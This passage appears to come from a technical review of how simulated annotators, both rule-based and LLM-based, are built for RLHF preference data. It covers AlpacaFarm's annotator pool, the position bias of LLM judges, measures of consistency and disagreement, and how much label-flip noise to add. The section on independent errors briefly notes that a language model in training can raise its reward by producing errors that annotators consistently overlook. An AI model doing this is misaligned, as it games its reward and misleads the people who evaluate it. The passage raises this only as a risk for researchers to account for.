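Open-ended questions have no reward function and usually no reference answer, so more recent simulations take the starting score from another model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses a reward model and in effect sets β to 1. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to rate the helpfulness of a text from 0 to 1, then applies the β rule to these ratings.

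Shi and colleagues wanted to test an interface that breaks long answers into short claims so that annotators can compare them more easily. One simulated annotator scored whole answers, and three others scored the separate claims. Two of those three ignored claims with little relevance to the question, and one of these two also gave extra weight to similar claims that appeared in both answers. Shi and colleagues varied β from 0 to 10 and compared the simulated choices with human preference labels for 50 pairs of answers. All three claim-based annotators were more accurate than the whole-answer annotator when β was below 2, and the one that also weighted similar claims was the most accurate at every value of β.

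The scale of the scores makes this result hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe the score of a decomposed answer as an average, but their formula adds the scores of its claims. Suppose two answers have ten claims each, scoring 0.6 per claim in one and 0.5 in the other. The sums differ by 1, while scores for the whole answers might differ by only 0.1. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and only 52% when it is 0.1. If the simulation did use sums, splitting answers into claims would improve accuracy at low β simply by widening the gap between scores.

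Shi and colleagues also tested the interface on 160 people. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with the ordinary interface to 66.3% with the new one. Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, it rose by 6.4 percentage points, a somewhat larger benefit, as the simulation had suggested. But the test supports the direction of the simulated result more than its size, because nobody had matched β to the participants' error rate.

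Shi and colleagues note that their simulated annotators also gave every claim equal attention, whereas people concentrate on some comparisons and skim others. Changing β affects how often an annotator departs from its score, but not which parts of an answer go into the score.

### Chosen parameters and independent errors

The spread σ(s) is the only parameter in these simulations that comes from measurements of people. Lee and colleagues chose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 without fitting them to human labels, and acknowledge that their annotators may not match real behaviour exactly. The 10% mistake rate looks low for beginners. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated robot learning backflips, nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function designed by experts. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable differences of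 opinion about what a good backflip looks like. Still, an algorithm's success with 10% random mistakes is weak evidence that it would work with such annotators.

β is the only unknown in the choice rule, so fitting it to human labels would be straightforward where the same pairs also have scores.

Given the true scores, the choice rule, the random mistakes and the normal noise all generate each error independently of other errors, of who the annotator is and of what the answer contains. A better value of β would not fix this. Myopia is an exception, because it distorts the same pair in the same way every time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the particular text, and suggest modelling individual annotators as a next step.

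Kreutzer and colleagues measured the consistency of student raters with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. On the five-point scale, alpha was 0.23 between students but averaged 0.40 when the same student rated a translation twice. For pairwise comparisons, the figures were 0.24 and 0.51. The students were far from consistent, but they agreed with themselves more than with one another, so some of what looks like noise in the pooled labels is stable personal taste.

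Independent errors average out across labels, but shared errors do not. If each label has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, the majority of 21 labels on a pair is wrong only 0.6% of the time. But if all the annotators overlook the same kind of factual error and therefore prefer the worse answer on a quarter of pairs, the majority is wrong on 25% of pairs however many labels the researcher collects. A reward model pools evidence across similar pairs in much the same way, so a simulation with only independent errors will exaggerate the value of collecting more labels. It will also miss a risk later in training, when the language model can raise its score by producing more of the errors that annotators consistently overlook.

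## Why is a single LLM annotator too consistent?

An LLM annotator doesn't need a true score, but with a single prompt it varies too little. The first GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues tried agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But its variance was only 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers, and models trained on its labels showed no overoptimization.

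The two similar agreement rates have different causes. Crowdworkers often disagree with the majority because their labels vary so much. GPT-4 seldom changes its label, so its disagreements come mostly from chance in the human majority and from consistent preferences that the crowd doesn't share. If all pairs were equally hard, an annotator with a variance of 0.1 and the same preferences as the crowd would match the majority about 77% of the time, 12 points more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's shortfall is smaller if difficulty varies, because no annotator can reliably predict the majority on a pair that splits people evenly.

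### One model, one prompt, temperature 0

Crowdworkers have different tastes and may be tired or distracted, whereas every GPT-4 label comes from the same prompt and the same weights. GPT-4 also processes each request independently, so the quality of its labels doesn't decline as it makes more comparisons.

Temperature removes much of the variation that is left. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible label, and the temperature T controls how closely its choices follow these probabilities. If the model gives answer A a probability p, it picks A with probability

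p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

If the model gives A a probability of 0.8, it picks A 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 94% of the time at temperature 0.5. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Dubois and colleagues ran their single GPT-4 annotator at temperature 0, so its labels were as consistent on a pair where it gave the preferred response a probability of 55% as on one where it gave 99%.

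Using only one prompt also contributes to the excess consistency. Yagubyan reworded an annotation prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks with two models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority was based on only 20 trials. Still, people presumably interpret the same guideline differently, and a simulation with one fixed prompt omits that variation.

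It is less clear how much of the human variance comes from fatigue and inattention. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers took about 37 seconds per comparison, so haste probably played some part. But careful people also disagree. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 graduate-level annotators, who spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each difficult comparison. Two annotators comparing the same difficult pair still gave conflicting verdicts 33% of the time.

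The human variance of 0.35 includes differences between people, so a single AlpacaFarm crowdworker who labelled every pair four times would probably have had a lower variance too. Nobody collected those labels, so GPT-4 may be only a little more consistent than one person, though it is certainly too consistent to simulate a group of a dozen.

### The order of the answers

An LLM annotator with a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0 can still vary in its judgments. Temperature 0 is meant to rule out random sampling, but the order of the two answers still changes, and so, according to AlpacaEval's documentation, can the order of the pairs when one prompt contains several. LLM annotators often favour whichever answer comes first, so Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers.

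AlpacaEval's recommended GPT-4 annotator shows how large this effect could be. It runs at temperature 0 and sees one pair per prompt, so shuffling the order of the pair is the only intended source of variation in its labels. Suppose the order determines its label on a share s of pairs. Shuffling makes the label on these pairs a coin toss, with a variance of 0.5. Every other pair has a variance of 0, so the overall variance is s/2. The measured variance is 14.6%, so the annotator would be choosing by position on about 29% of pairs.

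If a single LLM annotator's choices vary only with the order of the answers, that variation is a poor substitute for differences of taste. When the order is random, the annotator chooses answer A with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it cannot reproduce a 70% preference for A among people. It may at least be uncertain about the right pairs, since order should matter most when two answers are about equally good.

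The figure of 0.1 is somewhat uncertain, because AlpacaEval's table lists what appears to be the same GPT-4 annotator from AlpacaFarm with a variance of 19.3%, or about 0.19. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two measurements, or the batches of five pairs may have been shuffled more thoroughly for the second. Both figures are well below the human one, but a simulation that starts at 0.19 needs much less added variability than one that starts at 0.1.

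### An unreliable model can match the human figure

Some LLM annotators do vary as much as people. This selection from AlpacaEval's results ends with the scores that random guessing would produce:

| Annotator | Variance | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 14.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 18.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 19.3% | 66.4% |
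| text-davinci-003 | 22.7% | 64.1% |
| ChatGPT | 34.1% | 57.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The strongest models in the full table have variances between about 8% and 24%. The 2023 version of ChatGPT almost exactly matches the human variance, but it is the worst LLM annotator in the table, so variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a simulator. A program with the same variance and majority preferences as the crowd would match the human majority about 65% of the time. ChatGPT matched it 57% of the time, which is 7 points better than guessing, compared with 16 points for a crowdworker.

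ChatGPT's variation looks like plain unreliability. Dubois and colleagues found it more sensitive than GPT-4 to prompt format, and it often replied that neither answer was better even when explicitly told to choose. The prompt also affects how much it varies. They report that each annotator in the AlpacaFarm pool, taken alone, had a variance below 0.2, including four based on ChatGPT with other prompts.

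Low variance can be just as misleading, because a crude rule can produce it. The annotator that always picks the longer answer has a variance of 0 and still matches the human majority 62% of the time. Llama 3 70B, the most consistent LLM in the table, preferred the longer answer in 79% of pairs with a clear difference in length, compared with 64% for the crowdworkers. Some of its consistency may come from relying more heavily on length.

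### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of AlpacaFarm's variance measurement with models from 2025 or 2026. The available evidence uses other measures, and most of it is about models that are no longer at the frontier.

Yagubyan's study is the closest thing to a repeat. Its two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, matched their own majority verdicts 86% of the time at temperature 1. Converting this figure with the formula for V, separately for the 14 steady and 15 unsteady tasks, gives a variance of about 0.18, half that of the AlpacaFarm crowd. The pairs in Yagubyan's study were deliberately close, so people would probably vary by more than 0.35 on them.

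At temperature 0, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which correspond to variances of roughly 0.03 and 0.1. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. The order of the answers seems at least as likely a cause, assuming these trials shuffled it as the main experiment did. GPT-4.1-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 7 of the 29 tasks, and about a third of its verdicts on those tasks went against the majority. If order alone had decided these verdicts, about 38% of them would have been in the minority over ten trials, which is close to the observed share.

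The two models' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%). Comparing this with 86% understates the difference, because the 86% figure is for single verdicts, and two majorities from the same model would almost always match. However, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict was a tie in three of the seven mismatches, so the two models' verdicts favored opposite answers on at most four tasks. With 29 tasks and one provider, this is weak evidence that changing the model adds variation that repeated sampling does not.

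Feng and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that LLMs are too consistent. The researchers showed a model each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often its two verdicts disagreed. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models. Both answers in every hard pair came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and pairs in RLHF training data also come from a single model.

| Annotator | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
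|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

Ten of the 13 general-purpose models were less consistent than people on the hard pairs. The human figures come from 50 questions, whereas the models answered 650. Each model also judged both orders of a pair, while the two orders always went to different people, so the human figure measures how often two people disagree, apart from any effect of order.

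The test also exaggerates how much a model would vary as a simulated annotator. It always reverses the answers, which exposes every verdict that depends on position. A simulation shuffles the answers, so two labels for the same pair are based on the same order half the time. If GPT-5-Chat's inconsistency came entirely from order, two of its shuffled labels would disagree on about 22% of hard pairs, while two people disagree on 33%. Under the same assumption, Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent of the 13 models, would disagree with itself on 29%.

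Feng and colleagues ran the models at their default temperatures, so sampling would raise these rates. But changing the temperature made little difference to inconsistency, which suggests that order matters more. The models' criteria may also have shifted from one comparison to the next. When a model wrote down criteria for a question first and used them for every pair of answers, its inconsistency fell by 16%. LLMs probably still vary less than a group of people on hard pairs, though by a smaller margin than the AlpacaFarm figures suggest.

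Models look steadier when they score one answer at a time, because there is no answer order to vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's scores, and LLaMA, the more consistent model, overrated answers by 23 points on average.

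This experiment is good evidence that a consistent annotator can be inaccurate, but it does not show that people vary more. The average correlation between any two of the nine people was 0.97, which is very high for ratings of writing and reasoning. The answers came from a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so perhaps most of them were obviously good or obviously bad.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three LLM annotators agreed with one another more closely than three people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 against 0.69. Adding more models to a simulation will therefore not necessarily make its annotations vary as much as people's do. Consistent annotators can also be fairly accurate, as the LLMs' average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the people's average.

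### When low variance is an advantage

An annotator used to judge which of two models is better should give the same answer each time it sees the same comparison. AlpacaEval's documentation suggests a variance below about 0.2 for this purpose. Its GPT-4 annotator matches the human majority more often than a crowdworker does (69% against 66%), partly because its variance is low.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for consistency. It considers tasks that estimate a group's average opinion, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of this share, whereas an LLM's estimate may be biased but hardly varies.

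Their argument rests on a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k estimates:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here V is the variance of one estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. A single woman's answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the average of four independent answers has an expected squared error of 0.21 / 4 = 0.0525, or a typical error of about 23 percentage points. An LLM that answered 47% every time would therefore be about as accurate as the four women's average.

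Amin and colleagues tested how accurately an LLM estimates a group's opinion of 120 online comments, using answers from at least 50 members of the group as the truth for each comment. One LLM estimate of women's opinion was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. For women, men and non-binary people, one LLM estimate was also more accurate than one person's guess at the group's view. Asking the same LLM repeatedly helped only slightly, because its bias stays the same.

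Estimates based on people's direct answers become more accurate as researchers collect more answers, so a large enough sample will be more accurate than the LLM. Amin and colleagues also expect that people will still be needed for rare or narrowly defined groups, which a model may have learned little about, and where a group's participation matters in itself. They found that letting a model reason at length could make its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply its own standard instead of predicting what the group would say.

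A simulator could also use a good estimate of the average. It could ask an LLM what share of people would choose answer A, then draw each label at random with that probability, so the labels would vary even if the estimate stayed the same. Amin and colleagues worked with toxicity ratings, so it remains to be seen whether LLMs can estimate this share accurately for pairs of answers.

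## How much variability does a pool of LLM annotators add?

Another way to get varied labels is to pick one of several LLM annotators at random for each label. Dubois and colleagues did this with a pool of 13, whose labels varied more than those of any single annotator in it but less than the crowdworkers' labels.

### Thirteen annotators from three models

All 13 annotators use OpenAI models. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs presented at once, and whether they ask for the verdict in plain text or JSON. One GPT-4 prompt also tells the model to prefer long answers, and another tells it to prefer short ones.

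All the annotators sample at temperature 1.0 with no cut-off for unlikely words, and the program shuffles the two answers each time. Each annotator has two versions of its prompt, which differ only in their worked examples. One is for instructions that come with a separate input text, such as a paragraph to edit, and the other is for instructions without one.

Worked examples make a prompt long and expensive, so the GPT-4 annotators label up to five pairs per prompt to spread the cost. Dubois and colleagues could fit 20 pairs without much loss of quality, and found that batching worked better when the worked examples were also batched and every part was numbered. To stop ChatGPT from refusing to choose, they made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its replies, or asked for a JSON object with a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first answer was better.

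The 13 annotators date from different stages of the project, so the team probably used the ones it had accumulated rather than calculating how many a pool needs. The exact prompts are in AlpacaFarm's public code. The published variance applies to these three models, so a pool rebuilt with newer models would need its variance measured again.

### One preference pair in the pool

Suppose that, for the user who wants help with their handwriting, answer A is a long list of exercises and answer B is a few encouraging lines. The program first draws one of the 13 annotators at random, in this example a ChatGPT annotator that replies in JSON. The instruction has no separate input text, so the program picks the version of the prompt for that case. It then shuffles the answers, which puts B first. ChatGPT writes a sentence of explanation followed by "false", which means that the first answer, B, is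 not the better one. The program undoes the shuffle and records a label for A.

If the program labels the pair again, it may draw the GPT-4 annotator that favours short answers and record a label for B. How often the label changes depends on each annotator's chance of choosing A. Here are some made-up chances for this pair:

| Annotators | Number | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary prompts | 3 | 90% |
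| GPT-4, told to prefer long answers | 1 | 100% |
| GPT-4, told to prefer short answers | 1 | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 60% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 70% |

The average over all 13 is 69%, so on this pair the pool behaves like one annotator with a 69% chance of choosing A. Two labels from separate draws differ 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). If the same annotator gave both labels, the labels would differ 33% of the time on average. Most of the variation in this example comes from randomness within each annotator, and switching between annotators adds the rest.

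### A variance of 0.26

The pool's variance on the test pairs was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers. If all pairs were equally hard, two labels from the pool would differ on 32% of pairs, and labels from two crowdworkers would differ on 39%. The pool's figures don't include the random label flips added for training.

Pooling doesn't account for the whole increase in variability over the first GPT-4 annotator's 0.1, because the pool's members ran at a higher temperature and some used weaker models. But no member reached 0.2 alone, so switching between them added at least 0.06 to the variability of the most variable member.

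The pool's agreement rate was 65%, almost as high as a crowdworker's. Some single prompts had higher rates, but Dubois and colleagues rejected them as simulators because one prompt doesn't reproduce the differences between people.

AlpacaFarm also plots how often each pair of its simulated annotators agreed. The annotators formed three visible clusters, one each for GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, and the paper concludes that the underlying model was the largest source of variability. This suggests that changing the examples, batch size or output format while keeping the same model adds comparatively little.

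The clusters are decent evidence for this, although the pool wasn't designed to separate the effects of model and prompt. Prompt formats differed between models, so some of the gap between clusters may come from the prompts. The prompt played a larger role in Yagubyan's small study, where rewording it changed the majority verdict about as often as switching models did. Neither study compared enough prompts and models to separate the two effects reliably.

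A prompt probably matters more when it changes what the annotator is supposed to value. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) made two annotators from GPT-4o, telling one to treat content about weapons as safe and the other to treat content about drugs as safe. When they fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels, the first model relied on features related to drugs and the second on features related to weapons, so the instructions had produced two consistent standards from one LLM. AlpacaFarm's long-answer and short-answer prompts are a mild version of this, but account for only two of its 13 annotators. Prompts that describe particular people go further.

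### Why pooling has a ceiling

A pool adds variability only where its members disagree. If they all make the same mistake on a pair, the label is the same whichever one the program draws.

Suppose each annotator always gives the same label to the same pair, and departs from the most common human answer on 27 pairs out of 100. This is about how often a crowdworker departs from it under the simple model with q = 0.73. The variety of the pool then depends on how many of these departures the annotators share:

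| Departures shared by every annotator | Pairs on which two different annotators disagree | Variance if every label comes from a different annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 27 | 39 of 100 | 0.35 |
| 15 of 27 | 21 of 100 | 0.15 |
| 27 of 27 | 0 of 100 | 0 |

In the first row, the annotators choose the less popular answer independently of one another and vary as much as the crowd. In the second, they all choose it on the same 15 pairs, and each independently chooses it on 12 of the remaining 85. The annotators are as accurate as before, but the variance falls by more than half. In the last row, drawing an annotator at random has no effect.

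The agreement rate would not show any of this, because a single label matches the common answer 73% of the time in all three pools. Departures that annotators share appear as bias instead.

Enlarging the pool doesn't solve the problem either. With n annotators, the program draws the same one twice with probability 1/n. If two different annotators disagree on a share D of pairs, two labels drawn from the pool disagree on

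(1 − 1/n) × D

In the second row, D is 21%. A pool of 13 annotators reaches 19%, and a pool of 1,000 would reach only 21%. Thirteen annotators already provide most of the available variety, so effort is better spent finding annotators whose errors are less alike.

Real LLM annotators also vary when they label the same example again, which partly explains why AlpacaFarm's pool reached 0.26. Raising the temperature or using less reliable models would increase this variation. But an annotator can easily match the human variance just by being unreliable, as ChatGPT's poor labels showed.

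### How much do different LLMs disagree?

The strongest evidence that LLMs share judgments comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). Two of 33 graduate students compared each of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The students agreed on 59% of pairs when "no preference" counted as a third option. Their weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises opposite choices more than near misses, was 0.40. Five pairings of LLMs scored much higher, with four above 0.8 and one at 0.75.

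This comparison probably exaggerates how alike prompted annotators would be. Dsouza and Kovatchev calculated how predictable each answer was to each LLM and counted the more predictable one as preferred, rather than prompting the LLM to choose the better answer. This removes all randomness from sampling. Models trained on similar text may well rate the same sentences as predictable even if they would choose differently when prompted. In three of the five pairings, one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, and no model had more than eight billion parameters. The two pairings of models from different companies are more relevant, and they still scored 0.75 and above 0.8.

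The LLMs also tended to disagree with each other on different pairs than the students did. The correlation between the size of the two groups' disagreements was only about 0.1, and extra variability on the wrong pairs doesn't make a simulation more humanlike. But the human measurements were noisy. When the same students rated the answers separately instead of comparing them, the correlation between their disagreements in the two formats was just 0.2. With two people per pair, much of the apparent difference between easy and hard pairs is due to chance.

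Oesterling and colleagues found a fair amount of agreement among five LLMs on another task, labelling answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Two of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers. If each model always repeated its own label, two random draws from the pool would disagree on only 8 to 16%, because one time in five both draws would be the same model. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work in which people disagreed more than LLMs on safety tasks, but they did not measure this themselves. The LLMs' disagreement rates aren't directly comparable with AlpacaFarm's 39%, because deciding whether one answer is safe may be easier than choosing between two acceptable answers.

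More recent models can disagree considerably more. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) asked eight LLMs from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare versions of an answer that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. Averaged over six questions about each pair of versions, the kappa between two models was 0.40 when the advertisement had a sponsorship label and 0.38 when it did not.

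GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed more with one another than with models from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek. With the sponsorship label, the average kappa was 0.50 within the group of five and 0.34 between the five and the other three. The five come from different companies, so choosing one model from each company doesn't guarantee independent judgments. A pool of only these five would be less varied than it appears from the list of names.

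Some of the disagreement comes from the order of the answers. When Ai and colleagues asked which version was better overall, reversing the order changed a model's verdict in 25% of comparisons with labelled advertisements and 33% with unlabelled ones. Two different models that saw the answers in the same order disagreed on 27% and 31%, so changing the model made about as much difference as reversing the answers. As with Feng and colleagues' results, shuffling the answers in a simulation would halve the effect of order, so two labels from one model would disagree on about 13 to 16% of pairs if order were the only cause. Drawing from different models would therefore roughly double the variation. This is a better result for pooling than the two earlier studies would suggest, although the placement of advertisements is an unusual subject for comparison.

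*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader set of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. On average, two of its 21 LLM annotators agreed on the better answer 74% of the time. Two AlpacaFarm crowdworkers would agree on 61 to 65% of pairs, but they labelled different pairs from the LLMs, so the comparison is only suggestive. *JudgeProfile* also asked seven people to compare answers, and they agreed 62% of the time, but on just 23 cases, 21 of which were chosen because the models disagreed.

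The study is more useful for explaining where the disagreement comes from. Cao and colleagues asked each LLM to choose the better answer overall and to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. The models agreed on 88% of these narrower judgments. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better, yet all 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated the first more insightful.

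To measure how much each attribute mattered to a model, they fitted this formula to its choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d records which answer the model judged to have more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. The weights were stable for each model, with split-half reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. Between models, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61, and a similar 0.58 when the formula used the same attribute judgments for every model. Even two models from Google can add different priorities to a pool. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following the instruction than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

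This gives some reason to expect that a pool can imitate people who see the same qualities in two answers but value them differently. It is less likely to imitate people who notice different qualities. If most models overlook the same flaw, reweighting the flaws they do notice will not produce an annotator who catches it. High agreement on attributes also doesn't show that the judgments are right. There are some important exceptions to the high average agreement, though. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, so pooling can also add some variation in perception.

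Cao and colleagues then changed the weights but not the model or its attribute judgments, which raised average agreement with the datasets' own preference or correctness labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. One LLM might similarly serve as several annotators if each used a different set of weights. Cao and colleagues did not test this use, and the annotators would still share every mistake in the attribute judgments.

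### Matching the spread of human labels

A pool could vary by the right amount overall but on the wrong pairs. Suppose 90% of people choose answer A in one pair and 50% choose it in another, while the pool's rates are reversed. Both groups choose A 70% of the time overall and have the same variance, but the pool's probability is wrong by 40 percentage points on each pair. This error would not appear in the total share of A labels, but it would appear in the combination of agreement rates described earlier, HH + SS − 2HS.

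*Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) found a broadly similar gap in natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree about the answer for good reasons. The study gave LLMs the exact instructions given to human annotators and treated each reply as a separate participant's. It tried three sources of variety: different sampling settings, models of different sizes from the same family, and entirely different models.

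Pools of models could produce label distributions similar to the human ones, but the models still made distinctive judgments and disagreed with one another in different patterns from people. Their written explanations were also longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that LLMs can help generate diverse annotations but should not be treated as direct replacements for people. The task was natural language inference rather than preference labelling, but the result is a good reason to check individual pairs even when a pool's overall distribution looks right.

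### Drawing an annotator or taking a vote

Researchers also combine LLM annotators by majority vote, which reduces variability. AlpacaFarm draws one annotator for each label, so a minority view in the pool sometimes becomes the label. In a majority vote, every annotator answers and only the most common answer is kept.

In the handwriting example, a random draw gives answer A 69% of the time, for a variance of about 0.39. If all 13 annotators voted, the majority would choose A about 95% of the time, and the variance of repeated votes would be only about 0.05. The annotator that prefers short answers would almost never affect the result. A vote would also take 13 times as many LLM calls, and its labels would be less useful for simulating a varied crowd.

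Voting makes more sense for AI feedback, but shared errors limit the benefit there too. Ai and colleagues combined their eight models by majority vote. The vote matched human labels on 47.9% of judgments about labelled advertisements and 50.4% about unlabelled ones, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single model in each condition.

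## How much label noise is needed to reach human levels?

AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators still varied less than the crowdworkers, so Dubois and colleagues also flipped a quarter of its training labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of an individual annotator.

Before requesting a label for a pair, the program tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gets a label from the pool as usual. On tails, it skips the LLM and picks the winner at random. Half of all labels are therefore random, and half of those match the label the pool would have given, which leaves 25% reversed. Because the LLM labels only half of the pairs, training labels cost half as much as evaluation labels.

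### Same majority, lower agreement

Suppose the pool chooses answer A with probability p, and the program flips each label with probability ε. The new probability of a label for A is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With ε = 0.25, flipping labels halves the distance between p and 50%, so a 70% preference becomes 60% and a 30% preference becomes 40%. No preference crosses 50%, so the pool's favourite in each pair stays the same. Dubois and colleagues therefore call the noise "unbiased" and argue that the noisy and noiseless pools represent the same underlying preferences.

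Flipping makes individual labels less accurate. The pool matched the human majority on 65% of pairs, and flipping should lower this to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about 57.5%, compared with 66% for a crowdworker.

Dubois and colleagues left the noise out when they evaluated finished models, because it would not change the ranking. It would make the ranking harder to see by shrinking a ten-point difference in win rate to five points.

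The pool's measured bias fell from 0.38 to 0.35 with label flipping, but it should have risen towards 0.5, because noise makes a majority of four labels less reliable. Chance may explain part of this, or the paper may list the two figures in the wrong order.

### Past the human level

Flipping labels raised the variance from 0.26 to 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the human crowdworkers. The noisy pool's variance was therefore 0.08 above the human figure, almost as far from it as the noiseless pool's had been.

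The formula for V predicts this result well. A variance of 0.26 corresponds to q = 0.80, meaning each label has an 80% chance of favouring the pool's more common answer. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers q to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65, and the formula then gives a variance of 0.43.

By the same arithmetic, a flip rate ε of about 12% would have matched the human annotators, because flipping lowers q from 0.80 to 0.80 − 0.60ε and the target is 0.73. If half of all pairs are pure toss-ups and the rest are all equally hard, the required rate is about 14%. The sampling error in the human variance matters more than this assumption, and allows rates from about 7% to 16%.

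The right rate also depends on how much the annotator varies to begin with:

| Annotator | Variance without flips | Variance with 25% flips | Flip rate that gives 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that never changes its label | 0 | 0.33 | 27% |
| AlpacaFarm's first GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 0.38 | 22% |
| AlpacaFarm's pool | 0.26 | 0.43 | 12% |

Dubois and colleagues measured the variances of 0.10, 0.26 and 0.43. The other figures in the table, like the matching rates above, are calculated from the formula and do not appear in their paper. These calculations suggest that 25% noise would have been reasonable for a single consistent annotator but was too high for a pool that already varied a good deal.

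A 25% flip rate also looks too high as a model of one person's inconsistency. Someone with a fixed preference on every pair who reversed 25% of their answers at random would contradict themselves on 37.5% of pairs when labelling them a second time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). Two different AlpacaFarm crowdworkers would disagree on only 35 to 39%. A 25% flip rate therefore leaves almost no room for differences of taste between people, which the pool is supposed to supply. With 12% flips, the same person would contradict themselves on 21% of pairs, which seems more believable. Showing crowdworkers the same pairs twice would measure their inconsistency directly, but Dubois and colleagues did not do this.

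Published error rates for human labels don't establish how much noise to add, because they usually cover every source of disagreement at once. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to find suspicious labels in two public datasets. The model disagreed with 25% of the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. Reversing these labels led to better models, so a fair number were probably mistakes. But a rate like this is only suitable for a simulated annotator that would otherwise always pick the better answer. If the simulated annotators already make mistakes, adding noise at this rate counts some of the human error twice.

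These calculations all use the variance on test pairs. People and the pool may both vary more on the training pairs, so it is hard to say whether the matching rate would be higher or lower there.

### Why 25%?

Dubois and colleagues did not choose the flip rate by matching the human variance. They trained reward models on labels with four different flip rates, used each for best-of-n sampling, and looked for a win rate that rose and then fell as n grew. They chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced this overoptimization. (The running text gives one of the other rates as 0.17%, but the caption of the chart makes clear that it was 17.5%.)

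| Flip rate | Variance predicted by the formula | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | No |
| 17.5% | 0.39 | No |
| 25% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.48 | Yes |

Dubois and colleagues chose a noise level at which models trained on simulated labels showed overoptimization, as models trained on human labels had. The match with human behaviour is therefore partly circular, and the presence of overoptimization in simulated best-of-n sampling does not count as a successful prediction.

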